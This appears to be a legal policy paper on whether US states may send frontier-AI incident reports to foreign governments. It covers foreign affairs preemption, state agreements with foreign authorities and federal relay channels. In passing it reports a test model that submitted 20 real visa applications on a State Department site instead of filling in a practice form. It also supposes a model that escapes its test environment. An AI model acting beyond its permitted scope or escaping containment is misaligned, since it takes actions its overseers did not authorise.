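In *Gingery v. City of Glendale* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a city take a position on a different wartime atrocity. Glendale, California, had put up a monument to the women whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery, with a plaque urging Japan to accept responsibility. Some residents sued, and Japanese officials disliked the monument. The court held that local governments have traditionally put up memorials and expressed views on public matters, and that the monument had no more than an incidental effect on foreign affairs.

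The plaque on Glendale's monument criticized Japan more directly than California's insurance law criticized Turkey, so offending a foreign government cannot be the whole test. The insurance law gave people a legal claim that courts would have to enforce against foreign companies, while the monument required nothing of anyone. A warning from Cal OES to Ottawa would also require nothing of anyone, but it would give a foreign government confidential information, which the monument did not.

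### Applying the doctrine to AI incident reports

No court appears to have applied foreign affairs preemption to a state AI law. *Federalism and the New National Security* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2025) may be the closest academic discussion. It describes how states have recently used their police powers against perceived security threats such as TikTok, foreign-made drones and land purchases by foreigners. Those laws target foreign countries or companies much more directly than SB 53 does.

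The predictions below treat the duty to report separately from the act of sending a report. They assume that state law permits sending the report, which is doubtful in California and Illinois.

| Federal position | Company must report to the state | State sends the report abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No policy on AI incidents | Almost certainly lawful | Probably lawful, if the state does not sit in judgment on foreign governments |
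| US-China dialogue in progress | Very likely lawful | Probably lawful for Canada; doubtful for China |
| Signed executive agreement on AI incidents | Probably lawful, unless the agreement sets up a rival system | Probably unlawful if the agreement requires a single federal channel |

With no federal policy, only field preemption could block SB 53's duty to report, and the argument for it is weak. The law requires companies to tell a public safety office about dangers to the public, which is close to a state's traditional work. It does not single out any country or express an opinion about one. It looks much more like Souter's "blue sky" laws than like the Holocaust insurance law.

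A federal lawyer would point out that SB 53 covers foreign developers and injuries anywhere in the world. But as Koh and colleagues note, the Supreme Court recognized in 2023 that virtually all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders. The lawyer might also quote the governor's announcement of the law, which called California "a national leader" on AI (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). However, leading other American states is not foreign policy, and the same announcement says the law is meant to protect California's communities.

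A dialogue such as the one the United States and China announced in 2026 would probably have little effect on whether state reporting laws are preempted. American negotiators might prefer that Chinese companies did not have to report to California, but that preference would not have the force of law, and Judge Shubb held in the Quebec case that an intention to negotiate cannot displace state law. The State Department could send California a letter like Eizenstat's. After *Barclays* and *Medellín*, a letter unsupported by an agreement should not be enough to override the state's law, though a judge who read *Garamendi* broadly might disagree.

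A signed executive agreement on AI incidents is a greater threat to SB 53, depending on its terms. If each government only promises to warn the other about serious incidents, SB 53 would not obstruct the agreement. It might help, because Cal OES could send its reports to the federal officials responsible for the warnings.

Now suppose the agreement creates an international body that laboratories report to voluntarily, and that foreign governments joined because the United States promised their companies protection from compulsory reporting. This is close to the German arrangement, and a court could find that SB 53 undermined it. California would still have a better case than it had in 2003. SB 53 requires four items about a current danger instead of details of every policy sold in Europe over 25 years, and it keeps the reports confidential. California's interest in preventing injuries within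 the state is much stronger than its interest in foreign insurance records, so under *Garamendi* the federal government would have to show a clearer conflict.

The president might try to settle the matter with a clause in the agreement barring states from requiring AI incident reports. Souter's opinion suggests that such a clause would override state law, but only if the agreement was valid. The Supreme Court has mostly upheld agreements made by the president alone when they settled claims, sometimes as part of recognizing a foreign government. A promise that relieved companies in San Francisco of a future duty under California safety law would go well beyond those agreements. *Medellín* gives a court good reason to hold that the president needs Congress's authorization to make such a promise. If Congress had authorized the agreement, the president's case would be much stronger, as it was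 in *Crosby*.

An executive agreement could displace SB 53, as the German agreement displaced the insurance law, but only if it promised foreign governments or companies something that compulsory reporting to California took away. An agreement to exchange warnings probably would not displace it.

**Sending a report abroad.** If the federal government has no policy, a single warning to Canada about an attack on hospitals should survive, because it serves public safety and involves no judgment about Canada. The risk of preemption grows when the state has to choose among governments. Cal OES would presumably want to warn Canada but not send details of stolen weights to Russia. It might also want to know whether a foreign ministry can keep a secret, so state officials would have to assess how that country's laws work in practice and whether to believe its diplomats. Those assessments would be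 uncomfortably close to the ones Oregon's probate judges made in *Zschernig*.

The state could reduce this risk by relying on a federal list, such as one of countries with which the United States already shares information about cyberattacks. It could also limit itself to places where the same incident was causing harm. Under either rule, California officials would make fewer judgments about foreign governments.

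The choice of recipient would matter even more if the United States and China were negotiating over which incidents each would disclose. If Cal OES sent Beijing a report, it could give away something that American negotiators had hoped to trade, much as Massachusetts reduced what the president could offer Burma. The talks alone would not amount to a policy with legal force, so on Breedon's reading California should win. But a judge would probably be reluctant to side with a state emergency office over a written objection from the State Department, particularly if the report described a weakness in an American laboratory. The talks would give the federal government much less reason to object to a warning sent to Canada.

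A signed agreement could settle the question. Many governments prefer one office to handle urgent messages, so that they know which ones to trust. If the United States and Canada agreed to send all official AI incident reports through one such office, a separate message from California would conflict with the agreement's terms. California could no longer argue, as it could about the insurance law, that the agreement did not address what it was doing. The president's authority would also be firmer, because deciding how the United States sends official messages to another government is ordinary diplomacy. A court would probably stop California from sending the report but leave intact the laboratory's duty to file it.

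If the agreement created a federal channel without making it exclusive, preemption would be less certain. *Garamendi* lets a court infer a conflict from the policy behind an agreement, so the federal government could argue that two channels would cause confusion. California could reply that duplicate warnings about an attack on a hospital are better than no warning.

### The one-voice argument and its critics

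The best reason for limiting the states is that other countries may hold the whole United States responsible for what one state does. *Brief of Professor Saikrishna B. Prakash as Amicus Curiae* (Prakash 2026), which supports the oil companies in *Suncor*, quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning against leaving "the peace of the WHOLE" at the disposal of a part. Prakash is mainly concerned with states regulating what people do abroad. He argues that if Colorado can impose liability for emissions around the world, foreign governments will claim the same power over Americans.

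AI incidents give the one-voice argument some force. Suppose Cal OES mistakenly told Canada that the hospital attackers worked for the Chinese government. China would complain to the federal government, not California, and the president would have to deal with an accusation that no federal official had approved. Even an accurate message could reveal what American intelligence agencies knew.

Michael Glennon and Robert Sloane, the law professors who call national exclusivity a myth, think that claims that the country must speak with one voice in foreign affairs greatly exaggerate the law. Jack Goldsmith, also a law professor, argued in 1997 that judges should not strike down state laws merely because they think foreign relations might suffer. Congress and the president know more about diplomacy than judges do, and they can override a state when it causes a real problem. FindLaw's *State Foreign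 Policies After the Burma Case* points out that ordinary state laws on the death penalty, families and accidents have all provoked disputes with other countries. A rule against state laws that upset other countries would leave states with little they could safely do.

The critics also have some historical support. Koh and colleagues cite research by Michael Ramsey suggesting that the Constitution's framers did not expect a state law to fail merely because it conflicted with a foreign policy found in no treaty or statute. Prakash is less hostile to the states in his academic work than his brief might suggest. Baasch and Prakash (2016) argue that states retained some powers over foreign relations, but the Constitution does not protect those powers from Congress.

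Goldsmith's solution works better for laws than for emails, because Congress had years to respond to California's tax on multinationals but cannot recall a report once Cal OES has sent it to Ottawa. A state could answer this objection by giving the State Department a few hours' notice before sending anything, except when lives were in immediate danger, and by leaving it to federal officials to say which country was behind an attack. With those limits, the one-voice argument would be weak against a purely technical warning. It is even weaker against the duty to report, because a laboratory that files a form in Sacramento is not communicating with a foreign government.

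*Suncor* could change some of these predictions. Prominent supporters of the one-voice argument in that case include two former secretaries of state, Mike Pompeo and James Baker, who backed the oil companies in *Brief of Amici Curiae Senior Foreign Affairs Officials* (Pompeo, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reported that some justices seemed skeptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open. If the companies win on foreign affairs grounds, the federal government will have a stronger case against a state that sends AI reports abroad, even without an executive agreement. If the Court instead confines *Zschernig* to its facts, the Ninth Circuit may have to reconsider *Movsesian*, and California would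 face less legal risk in sending a warning that no federal policy forbids.

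## How states already exchange information with foreign authorities

State agencies already have agreements to share information with foreign governments, including one that covers highly confidential files. If New York's DFS office sent an AI incident report to Canada, it would differ from these exchanges mainly in subject. But the existing arrangements depend on laws about privacy, banking or emergencies, and none of them clearly covers reports from AI developers.

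### California's privacy regulator

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, signed its first declaration of cooperation with a foreign regulator, France's CNIL, in June 2024. The declaration sets up a framework for joint research, exchanging best practices and regular meetings (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CPPA Announces Cooperation with French Data Protection Authority*, 2024). CNIL (2024) also describes joint research on new technologies, which could well include AI. The agency signed a declaration with South Korea's privacy commission in January 2025 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *The PIPC and CPPA Come Together to Advance Privacy and Data Protection*, 2025) and announced a third, with the United Kingdom, in April 2025 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *The CPPA and UK ICO Sign Declaration of Cooperation*, 2025).

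The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published the third declaration, the *Declaration of Cooperation*, in full. Under it, the two regulators may tell each other about the "procedures and methods" they use in investigations, which is much less than sharing the evidence they collect. The declaration also excludes personal data. If both regulators were investigating the same data breach and wanted to exchange the victims' details, each would have to follow its own law, and they might need a separate written agreement.

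Most privacy case files are full of personal data, so the declaration does little to help regulators share them. It does provide for sharing some confidential material, which the receiving regulator must protect until five years after the declaration ends. But neither regulator has to send anything, and either may refuse a request for any reason. An AI incident report might contain no personal data, so a similar declaration about AI could cover more of the useful documents.

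Under the declaration's closing terms, the commitments do not depend on reciprocal action, each regulator keeps full discretion over how it carries them out, and either can leave with 30 days' notice. Courts look for similar features when they decide that an arrangement is not a compact under the Compact Clause, and a lawyer probably wrote the terms with that in mind. California could copy them into a memorandum on AI incidents.

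The agency's legal authority would be harder to copy. According to the declaration, California law directs the agency to collaborate with data protection authorities in other countries. SB 53 gives Cal OES no such direction. This contrast slightly strengthens the view that SB 53's list of recipients is complete, since California law can mention foreign authorities where they are meant to be included.

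### New York's agreements with bank supervisors

A better precedent for sending confidential reports abroad comes from the New York Department of Financial Services, which houses the office that will receive AI reports. In August 2021 the department signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with the European Central Bank. The European Central Bank supervises banks in the euro area, some of which operate in New York, so each authority often has information about a bank that the other needs.

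Under the memorandum, each authority tries to give the other any information it needs to supervise those banks, on request or on its own initiative. A request must explain the facts behind it, its purpose and why the information is relevant. In an urgent case, an official can make the request by telephone and confirm it in writing within five working days. The authorities may exchange information from whistleblowers and tell each other about penalties they have not made public. If either learns that a crisis is developing at a bank, it will try to inform the other immediately.

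Under the confidentiality rules, the recipient may use the information only for lawful supervisory purposes and needs written consent before giving it to anyone else. If a law requires the recipient to disclose a document and the sender objects, the recipient should take reasonable steps to resist disclosure, including going to court.

The memorandum also gives advance consent to some onward sharing. The European Central Bank may pass New York's information to 21 national supervisors, and New York may pass European information to the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Whichever authority passes information on must report the disclosures monthly. An AI memorandum could similarly give advance consent for a Canadian ministry to warn provincial hospitals, while preventing it from giving the report to the laboratory's competitors.

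Under European law, the European Central Bank may sign such agreements only with foreign authorities whose confidentiality rules are equivalent to the European Union's. A foreign government might set the same condition before sharing information with an American AI office. New York would then have to show that it could keep information confidential, as well as require others to do so.

The memorandum is only a "statement of intent". It creates no enforceable rights, and either authority can end it on 30 days' notice, though information already exchanged stays confidential.

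The department has a similar agreement with the European Banking Authority, the *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation and Information Exchange*. Retail Banker International reported another with the Bank of Israel that covers money laundering and terrorism financing as well as ordinary supervision. One of the department's predecessors, the New York State Banking Department, had already signed an agreement with Dubai's financial regulator in 2010, according to the Dubai Financial Services Authority's *DFSA Signs MoU With Leading US Banking Regulator* (2010).

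These agreements cover terrorism financing, a sensitive diplomatic subject, so it would be hard to argue that a state agency can never discuss national security with a foreign government. But their existence doesn't show that a court would uphold them, because perhaps nobody has had a reason to sue.

### Whether New York's banking powers reach AI reports

The department probably cannot use its banking memoranda to send AI reports abroad. It signed the European memorandum "on the basis of the New York Banking Law", and the memorandum covers companies that the two authorities supervise under their financial legislation. Filing a disclosure statement with the DFS office does not make a frontier developer a bank. And the European Central Bank may ask only for information that it needs to supervise banks.

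The two subjects could still overlap. Suppose the people who stole the San Francisco laboratory's model used it to attack a German bank with a branch in New York, and someone was injured. As a bank supervisor, the department could tell the European Central Bank about the attack, including what it had learned from the branch. The laboratory would also have filed an incident report with the DFS office under the RAISE Act. That report might contain the information the European supervisors needed, and the memorandum does not limit the department to sharing information from banks.

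However, the memorandum provides that it does not modify any New York law. The department's power to share the laboratory's report would therefore still depend on whether the term "other governmental entities" in the RAISE Act includes foreign ones. Even if it did, the European Central Bank would need New York's consent before warning a hospital, because it may use the information it receives only for bank supervision.

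The memoranda give some support to a broad reading of the RAISE Act, but they are weak evidence either way. Legislators put the DFS office in a department that had dealt with foreign governments for years, and they could have excluded those governments if they objected to the practice. However, the department's foreign agreements have their own basis in banking law, and legislators may have chosen the department because it knows how to supervise large companies.

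### Emergency offices and the Canadian provinces

Emergency agreements are closer in purpose to an AI incident report, since both are meant to help officials respond to danger. Congress has approved at least three such agreements between states and Canadian provinces.

The oldest of the three is the U.S. Congress' *Pacific Northwest Emergency Management Arrangement* (1998), whose members are Alaska, Idaho, Oregon, Washington, British Columbia and the Yukon. They exchange contact lists, plans for warning the public and selected emergency plans, and may ask each other for advice or help. The arrangement covers technological disasters and "undeclared hostilities", so a large cyberattack by a stolen AI model could qualify.

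In *Public Law 110-171* (2007), Congress approved a memorandum among the six New England states and five eastern provinces, including Quebec. It provides for "free exchange of information" about emergency capabilities, but only as far as the law allows. The phrase refers to things like how many ambulances a province can lend, and would be hard to apply to an AI laboratory's confidential report. The members must also help warn communities near or across their borders.

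Neither California nor New York is among the original members of these two agreements. The U.S. Congress' *State and Province Emergency Management Assistance Memorandum* (2013) names New York and Illinois, along with eight other states and the provinces of Alberta, Manitoba, Ontario and Saskatchewan. Members may share hazard analyses and help with alerts across the border. But a named state joins only when it adopts the agreement. In early 2026, EMAC, the organization through which American states help each other in emergencies, still listed New York and Illinois as "working towards membership".

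By June 2026 New York had changed its law to let its governor join both the 2013 agreement (New York State Senate, *Northern emergency management assistance compact*) and the New England one (New York State Senate, *International Emergency Management Assistance Compact*). The change does not by itself make New York a member of either. Once New York has entered an agreement, the governor must certify this to legislative leaders and the secretary of state (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the executive law*, 2026).

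If New York and Ontario both belonged to the agreement, New York could warn Ontario about the stolen model without sending the report itself. The DFS office could tell the state's emergency officials, who are plainly a "governmental entity", and they could alert Ontario that attackers were targeting hospitals, with no need to name the laboratory. Illinois would need fewer steps, because the emergency agency that receives AI reports is also the natural office to run the agreement. SB 315 would still restrict where that agency could send the report.

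The argument that these agreements override those state restrictions is weak. An agreement approved by Congress may have the force of federal law, but the 2013 agreement says that members "may" help with warnings, which an Illinois official can do without breaking SB 315. The Pacific Northwest arrangement expressly leaves each member's own laws in force.

California would have to join one of these agreements first. The 2013 text allows additional states to join, and since Congress approved that text, its consent arguably extends to them. None of the three agreements includes the Canadian national government, which would be a more likely partner than the provinces for exchanging intelligence about who stole the model.

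### Comparing the agreements

| | Privacy declaration with the UK | Banking memorandum with the European Central Bank | Emergency agreements with provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority under state law | An instruction to work with foreign privacy regulators | New York Banking Law | Each state's own legislation |
| What the parties share | Research, best practices and investigative methods | Confidential information about banks, including news of a crisis | Emergency plans, contact lists, hazard analyses and warnings |
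| Binding force | None | None; a statement of intent | Some mandatory wording, subject to state law; members can withdraw on 30 or 60 days' notice |
| Confidentiality | Lasts until five years after the declaration ends | Continues after the memorandum ends | No specific clause |
| Consent of Congress | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Granted in 1998, 2007 and 2013 |

Congress does not appear to have approved the agreement that protects secrets best. *State International Agreements* counts only about a dozen occasions since 1870 when Congress acted on a state's agreement with a foreign government. The agreements Congress approved dealt with bridges, firefighting, highways and emergency management.

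The different treatment of emergency and banking agreements does not show that only the emergency ones need congressional consent. The New England memorandum calls for congressional approval "if required", so its drafters seem to have been unsure. In *U.S. Steel*, the Supreme Court observed that states may submit agreements to Congress out of caution or convenience. Approval can also take years. States and provinces signed the New England memorandum in July 2000, but Congress did not consent until December 2007. The Pacific Northwest arrangement's official start date was more than two years before Congress approved it.

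States that joined the emergency agreements were also carrying out a policy the federal government had already adopted, which makes a conflict with federal foreign policy much less likely. An AI memorandum would lack this advantage without federal help. The United States and Canada signed a national agreement on emergency planning in 1986, and the Pacific Northwest arrangement refers to it. New York's 2026 bill describes the New England memorandum as authorized by the later renewal of the 1986 agreement.

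California could draft a decent AI memorandum from these documents, using the privacy declaration's language for avoiding binding promises and the banking memorandum's rules for handling confidential reports. But the state still lacks a statute that lets Cal OES share the reports, and a memorandum cannot substitute for one.

### How many agreements there are

Ryan Scoville's collection, built from records requests to agencies in all 50 states, is the broadest attempt to document state agreements with foreign governments. HeinOnline's index lists 94 agreements for California, more than for any other state, and 34 for New York. China is the most common partner, with 115, followed by Canada with 94. Most of the documents had never been published. The collection has since grown to nearly 1,300 commitments by Scoville's count, some dating from the 1940s.

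Those totals include old agreements. *State International Agreements* cites Scoville's 2023 article, which found more than 600 still in force. The true figure is almost certainly higher, since agencies answering a records request can release only what they find and are willing to share. The article also found that states began making many more agreements around 2000.

These numbers are of limited help on confidential reports, because a pledge to promote tourism counts the same as an agreement to exchange police files. But HeinOnline's categories include law enforcement, finance and emergency management, so closer precedents for AI reports may exist among documents that few people have read.

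The prominence of China could also make federal officials less tolerant. Scoville found agreements with Chinese authorities that were expressly meant to transfer technology in fields such as semiconductors and information technology, and China initiated most of them. In 2022 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a federal agency, warned state officials that China was exploiting its relationships with them. A state memorandum with a Chinese ministry on AI incidents would almost certainly attract a great deal of attention, while one with Canada might attract little.

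### Why Washington may not know about them

Federal officials used to take a stricter view of state agreements. In 1936 California asked the State Department whether it could agree with Baja California, in Mexico, to exempt each other's drivers from vehicle registration and fees. The department's legal adviser replied that this would need at least Congress's consent. After the Second World War the executive branch mostly stopped objecting to such agreements, and it often did not know about them.

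A dispute over water shows how the federal government can learn of a state's agreement with a foreign government. Missouri and the Canadian province of Manitoba signed a memorandum opposing water transfers that would have benefited North Dakota. In early 2001 Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota complained to the State Department, which had not been consulted. Many months later the department's legal adviser replied that the Constitution did not specifically make the executive branch responsible for enforcing the Compact Clause. The adviser enclosed a list of points the department would have raised if Missouri had consulted it.

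The main federal transparency law, the Case-Zablocki Act, does not fill this gap. It requires the secretary of state to send Congress the texts of international agreements every month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Since a 2022 amendment, the duty has also covered non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that a senior member of either foreign affairs committee requests in writing. The State Department must publish many of these texts, and those it has published under the act include a non-binding international understanding on the military use of AI.

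But the act applies to commitments by the national government. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it as requiring "U.S. government agencies" to report their agreements to the State Department. *State International Agreements* confirms that the United States has no formal system for reporting or publishing state agreements. If the Commerce Department signed a memorandum with Canada on AI incidents, Congress would probably receive a copy within weeks, but the act would not require California to tell the federal government if it signed the same text.

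That secrecy could hurt the state later. A State Department official who first heard about the memorandum from a Canadian diplomat would have good reason to be annoyed, and might object to an exchange that would have seemed harmless if California had mentioned it in advance. California could publish the memorandum without exposing any incident reports. New York and the European Central Bank agreed that either could post their memorandum online, except for the list of contacts.

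## Passing a state report to a foreign government through Washington

Of the four recipients on California's list, the federal government has by far the clearest authority to talk to Canada. If Cal OES sent its report on the hospital attack to a federal agency, and that agency told Ottawa, neither the Compact Clause nor foreign affairs preemption would be a problem, because California would be dealing only with the federal government. But state and federal officials must each choose to use this route, and neither group has a deadline.

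| Step | Who decides | Authority | Deadline | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to Cal OES | The laboratory has to report | SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | The laboratory misses the incident or decides that it does not qualify |
| Cal OES to a federal agency | Cal OES or the state's attorney general | SB 53, which permits but does not require it | None | Worries about trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
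| One federal agency to another | The agency holding the report | Its own statutes and agreements | None | Secrecy rules, or uncertainty about whose job it is |
| Federal agency to Ottawa | The agency, the State Department or the White House | The president's diplomatic powers and the agency's statutes | None | Classification, trade secret law or a decision to stay silent |

New York and Illinois officials have the same choice at the second step. State officials might also hesitate because the administration that would receive the report has spent the past year trying to displace the laws under which it was filed.

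### Which federal agency would take the report

SB 53 does not specify a federal agency, so Cal OES would have to pick one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, probably has the staff best able to understand what a model did. But CAISI works with developers by voluntary agreement and is not an emergency service.

For an attack on hospitals, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is a more natural choice. Its statute lists working with international partners on cyber incidents among its functions, and it often publishes joint warnings with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Under a 2022 federal law, certain critical infrastructure companies will also have to report cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency's final rule takes effect. That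 duty could apply to the hospital but would not apply to Cal OES.

The newest candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced on October 4 without specifying its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

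The task force began asking for incident reports within days. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form, but instead found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the task force responded by announcing that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design a process for these disclosures. The next day, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

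It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. No statute appears to let the task force punish a developer for not responding. One of its members, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can order companies to file reports, but only by a vote of the commission. The details may come soon. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which would fall around the middle of February 2027.

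If Michael's process works, federal officials will often hear about an incident before Cal OES does. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the federal government, and SB 53 would not have required a report to California because nobody was hurt. The state's copy would then serve mainly as a check on a laboratory that told California about an incident but not the federal government.

No statute requires Cal OES or the DFS office to notify CAISI, CISA or the task force, and no published agreement appears to commit them to do so. The closest they have to a standing link is the group of federal representatives at California's cybersecurity center. One of them might learn of a report by working alongside the people who received it, which is useful but not a dependable way to share reports.

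### The June 2026 order on model reviews

President Trump had already set up a way for federal officials to examine powerful models before their release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on June 2, 2026, directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.

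Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement. It does not require incident reports. The order defines a frontier model by its hacking ability, while the states use the amount of computing in training, so a model could meet one definition and not the other. An official said in August that the review framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but ThePrint reported that the review criteria were still unpublished shortly before the September summit with China.

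The reviews could give federal officials useful background on a model that later causes harm, but they could also make it harder to tell Canada about the model. The order subjects the government's access to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. If federal testers noticed in January that a model tended to escape its test environment, and the same model injured people in February, their promises to the developer might stop them from sharing what they had seen.

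Another part of the order could help foreign hospitals without sending anyone a report. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Department, to find software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. If the people who stole the San Francisco laboratory's model were exploiting an unknown flaw in hospital software, a patch would protect Canadian hospitals that used the same product.

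In September the president also announced a voluntary accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Internal controls might catch an incident earlier, but a company's promise to police itself does not give Cal OES or Canada a right to know what it finds.

### The incident channel with China

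The United States has announced an AI incident channel with China but no comparable one with Canada. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin talks on AI, and sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The two governments announced the channel after the leaders met again in Washington in September.

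*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions from the US and Chinese governments. The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version has "AI" instead of "SI". The quoted passages do not define an incident, name the offices at either end, set a deadline or commit either government to use the channel when something goes wrong.

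Bessent's earlier remarks suggest a high threshold for notification. According to Prompt Guy's newsletter *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (2026), he had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The theft of a frontier model might meet that standard, while an accident that injured three patients might not. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They may therefore have been more concerned with avoiding a confrontation than with warning hospitals.

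Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told ThePrint before the summit that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July, was more cautious, arguing that leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies could evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize follow-through. Cal OES could supply some of the facts such a process would need. But American officials would still have to decide whether to tell China about an attack on a California hospital, and nothing public explains how they would make that decision.

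### Whether federal officials can take or block a state's file

If the task force ordered Cal OES to hand over every incident report it receives, Cal OES could refuse, because no federal statute requires it to comply. If Congress passed such a statute, California might still have a constitutional defense.

Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not make state governments regulate for it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two county sheriffs challenged a federal law that made local police run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. The Supreme Court ruled for the sheriffs, 5 to 4, holding that the federal government cannot order state or local officers to carry out a federal regulatory program, even a temporary one. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court applied the rule to a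 federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting, holding that Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or forbid it from passing one.

Congress therefore could not make Cal OES investigate AI accidents for the federal government, or order California's legislature to require sharing with CISA. It is less clear whether Congress could demand documents that Cal OES already has. The *Printz* majority did not decide whether federal laws that only require states to provide information were valid, as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted in a separate opinion. Her example was a law requiring police to report missing children to the Justice Department. A demand for copies of AI reports looks fairly similar, and a court might well uphold it.

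Blocking a state from sending a report abroad would probably be easier. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), South Carolina challenged a federal law that limited how states could disclose or sell the personal details in drivers' records. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The law restricted what the state could do with its own database, and it also applied to private companies that resold the data. It did not require South Carolina to regulate its citizens or help enforce federal rules against them.

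Congress could copy that design. A law forbidding anyone, including companies and state offices, to send technical details of stolen model weights to a foreign government without federal permission would have a good chance of being upheld. A ban that applied only to state offices would be easier to challenge under *Murphy*. The federal government could reply that the anti-commandeering rule protects powers the states kept when they ratified the Constitution, and that dealing with foreign governments was never securely one of them. That reply seems strong for a ban on messages abroad, though the Supreme Court has not had to consider it.

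The simplest way around the problem is for the federal government to regulate the laboratory directly, because the laboratory has no protection from commandeering. Bills in Congress would have developers report to the Commerce Department. In 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large models report their safety test results and how they protected their weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A federal grand jury investigating the hospital attack could probably also subpoena the report from Cal OES, but grand jury secrecy would limit what prosecutors could pass on.

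### Classification and trade secrets

Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, lets officials classify only information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a report does not become classified merely because it describes something dangerous. The laboratory's report to Cal OES does not meet that test when it is filed. Once CISA or the intelligence director's office has a copy, officials could classify their analysis of it, and perhaps the copy itself, but that alone would not stop California from using the file it already had.

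Classification would delay the relay more often than prevent it. American officials routinely share classified documents with Canada, a close intelligence partner. But a Canadian ministry that received a classified warning might be unable to forward it to the hospitals under attack. Cal OES might also never learn what happened to its report, because a state official needs a security clearance to read the federal analysis. A task force led by the director of national intelligence seems more likely than CISA to produce a document that hospitals cannot see.

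The Trade Secrets Act could prevent federal officials from passing on an unclassified report. Under the Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authorization commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of the employee's job. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation supplies that authorization only if it has the force of law. So a memo from the task force encouraging openness with allies would not protect a CISA employee who sent the Canadian government the details of a laboratory's training methods.

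This should not prevent a useful warning. The date of the attack, the attackers' network addresses and a way to detect them would rarely include a trade secret, and CISA could remove any that appeared. But an official who has a complicated report and is worried about violating a criminal statute may delay the warning to consult a lawyer.

California's public records exemption would not bind a federal agency that received the report. The federal Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for classified material and confidential business information would determine whether outsiders could obtain the federal copy. A Canadian agency could file a request with CISA, but a request to the intelligence director's office would be futile because the act bars intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments that request them.

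### Radioactive materials: from a state regulator to the IAEA

State officials have relayed safety reports through the federal government for decades. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can give a state authority over most radioactive materials used in medicine and industry. About 40 states have accepted this authority, including California, New York and Illinois.

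If someone steals a powerful radioactive source from a hospital in Fresno, the hospital must telephone California's regulators immediately. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) procedures call on the state to report significant events to the NRC's operations center within 24 hours, and the NRC posts most of these reports online. For an accident that could spread radiation across a border, a 1986 treaty adopted after the Chernobyl disaster requires the United States to notify affected countries "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The hospital theft is closer to the cases covered by the IAEA's voluntary database of lost and stolen nuclear material.

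The hospital must report the theft of a radioactive source even if the source has not hurt anyone, whereas a laboratory that loses its model weights must report to Cal OES only after an injury. The states also have a reason to cooperate that Cal OES lacks, because the NRC reviews each state's program and can take its authority back if the program is inadequate. This arrangement does not violate the anti-commandeering rule because the states volunteered for it. Congress could offer California a similar bargain on AI by letting it keep its reporting law in return for prompt copies of the reports.

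### Disease outbreaks and the withdrawal from the WHO

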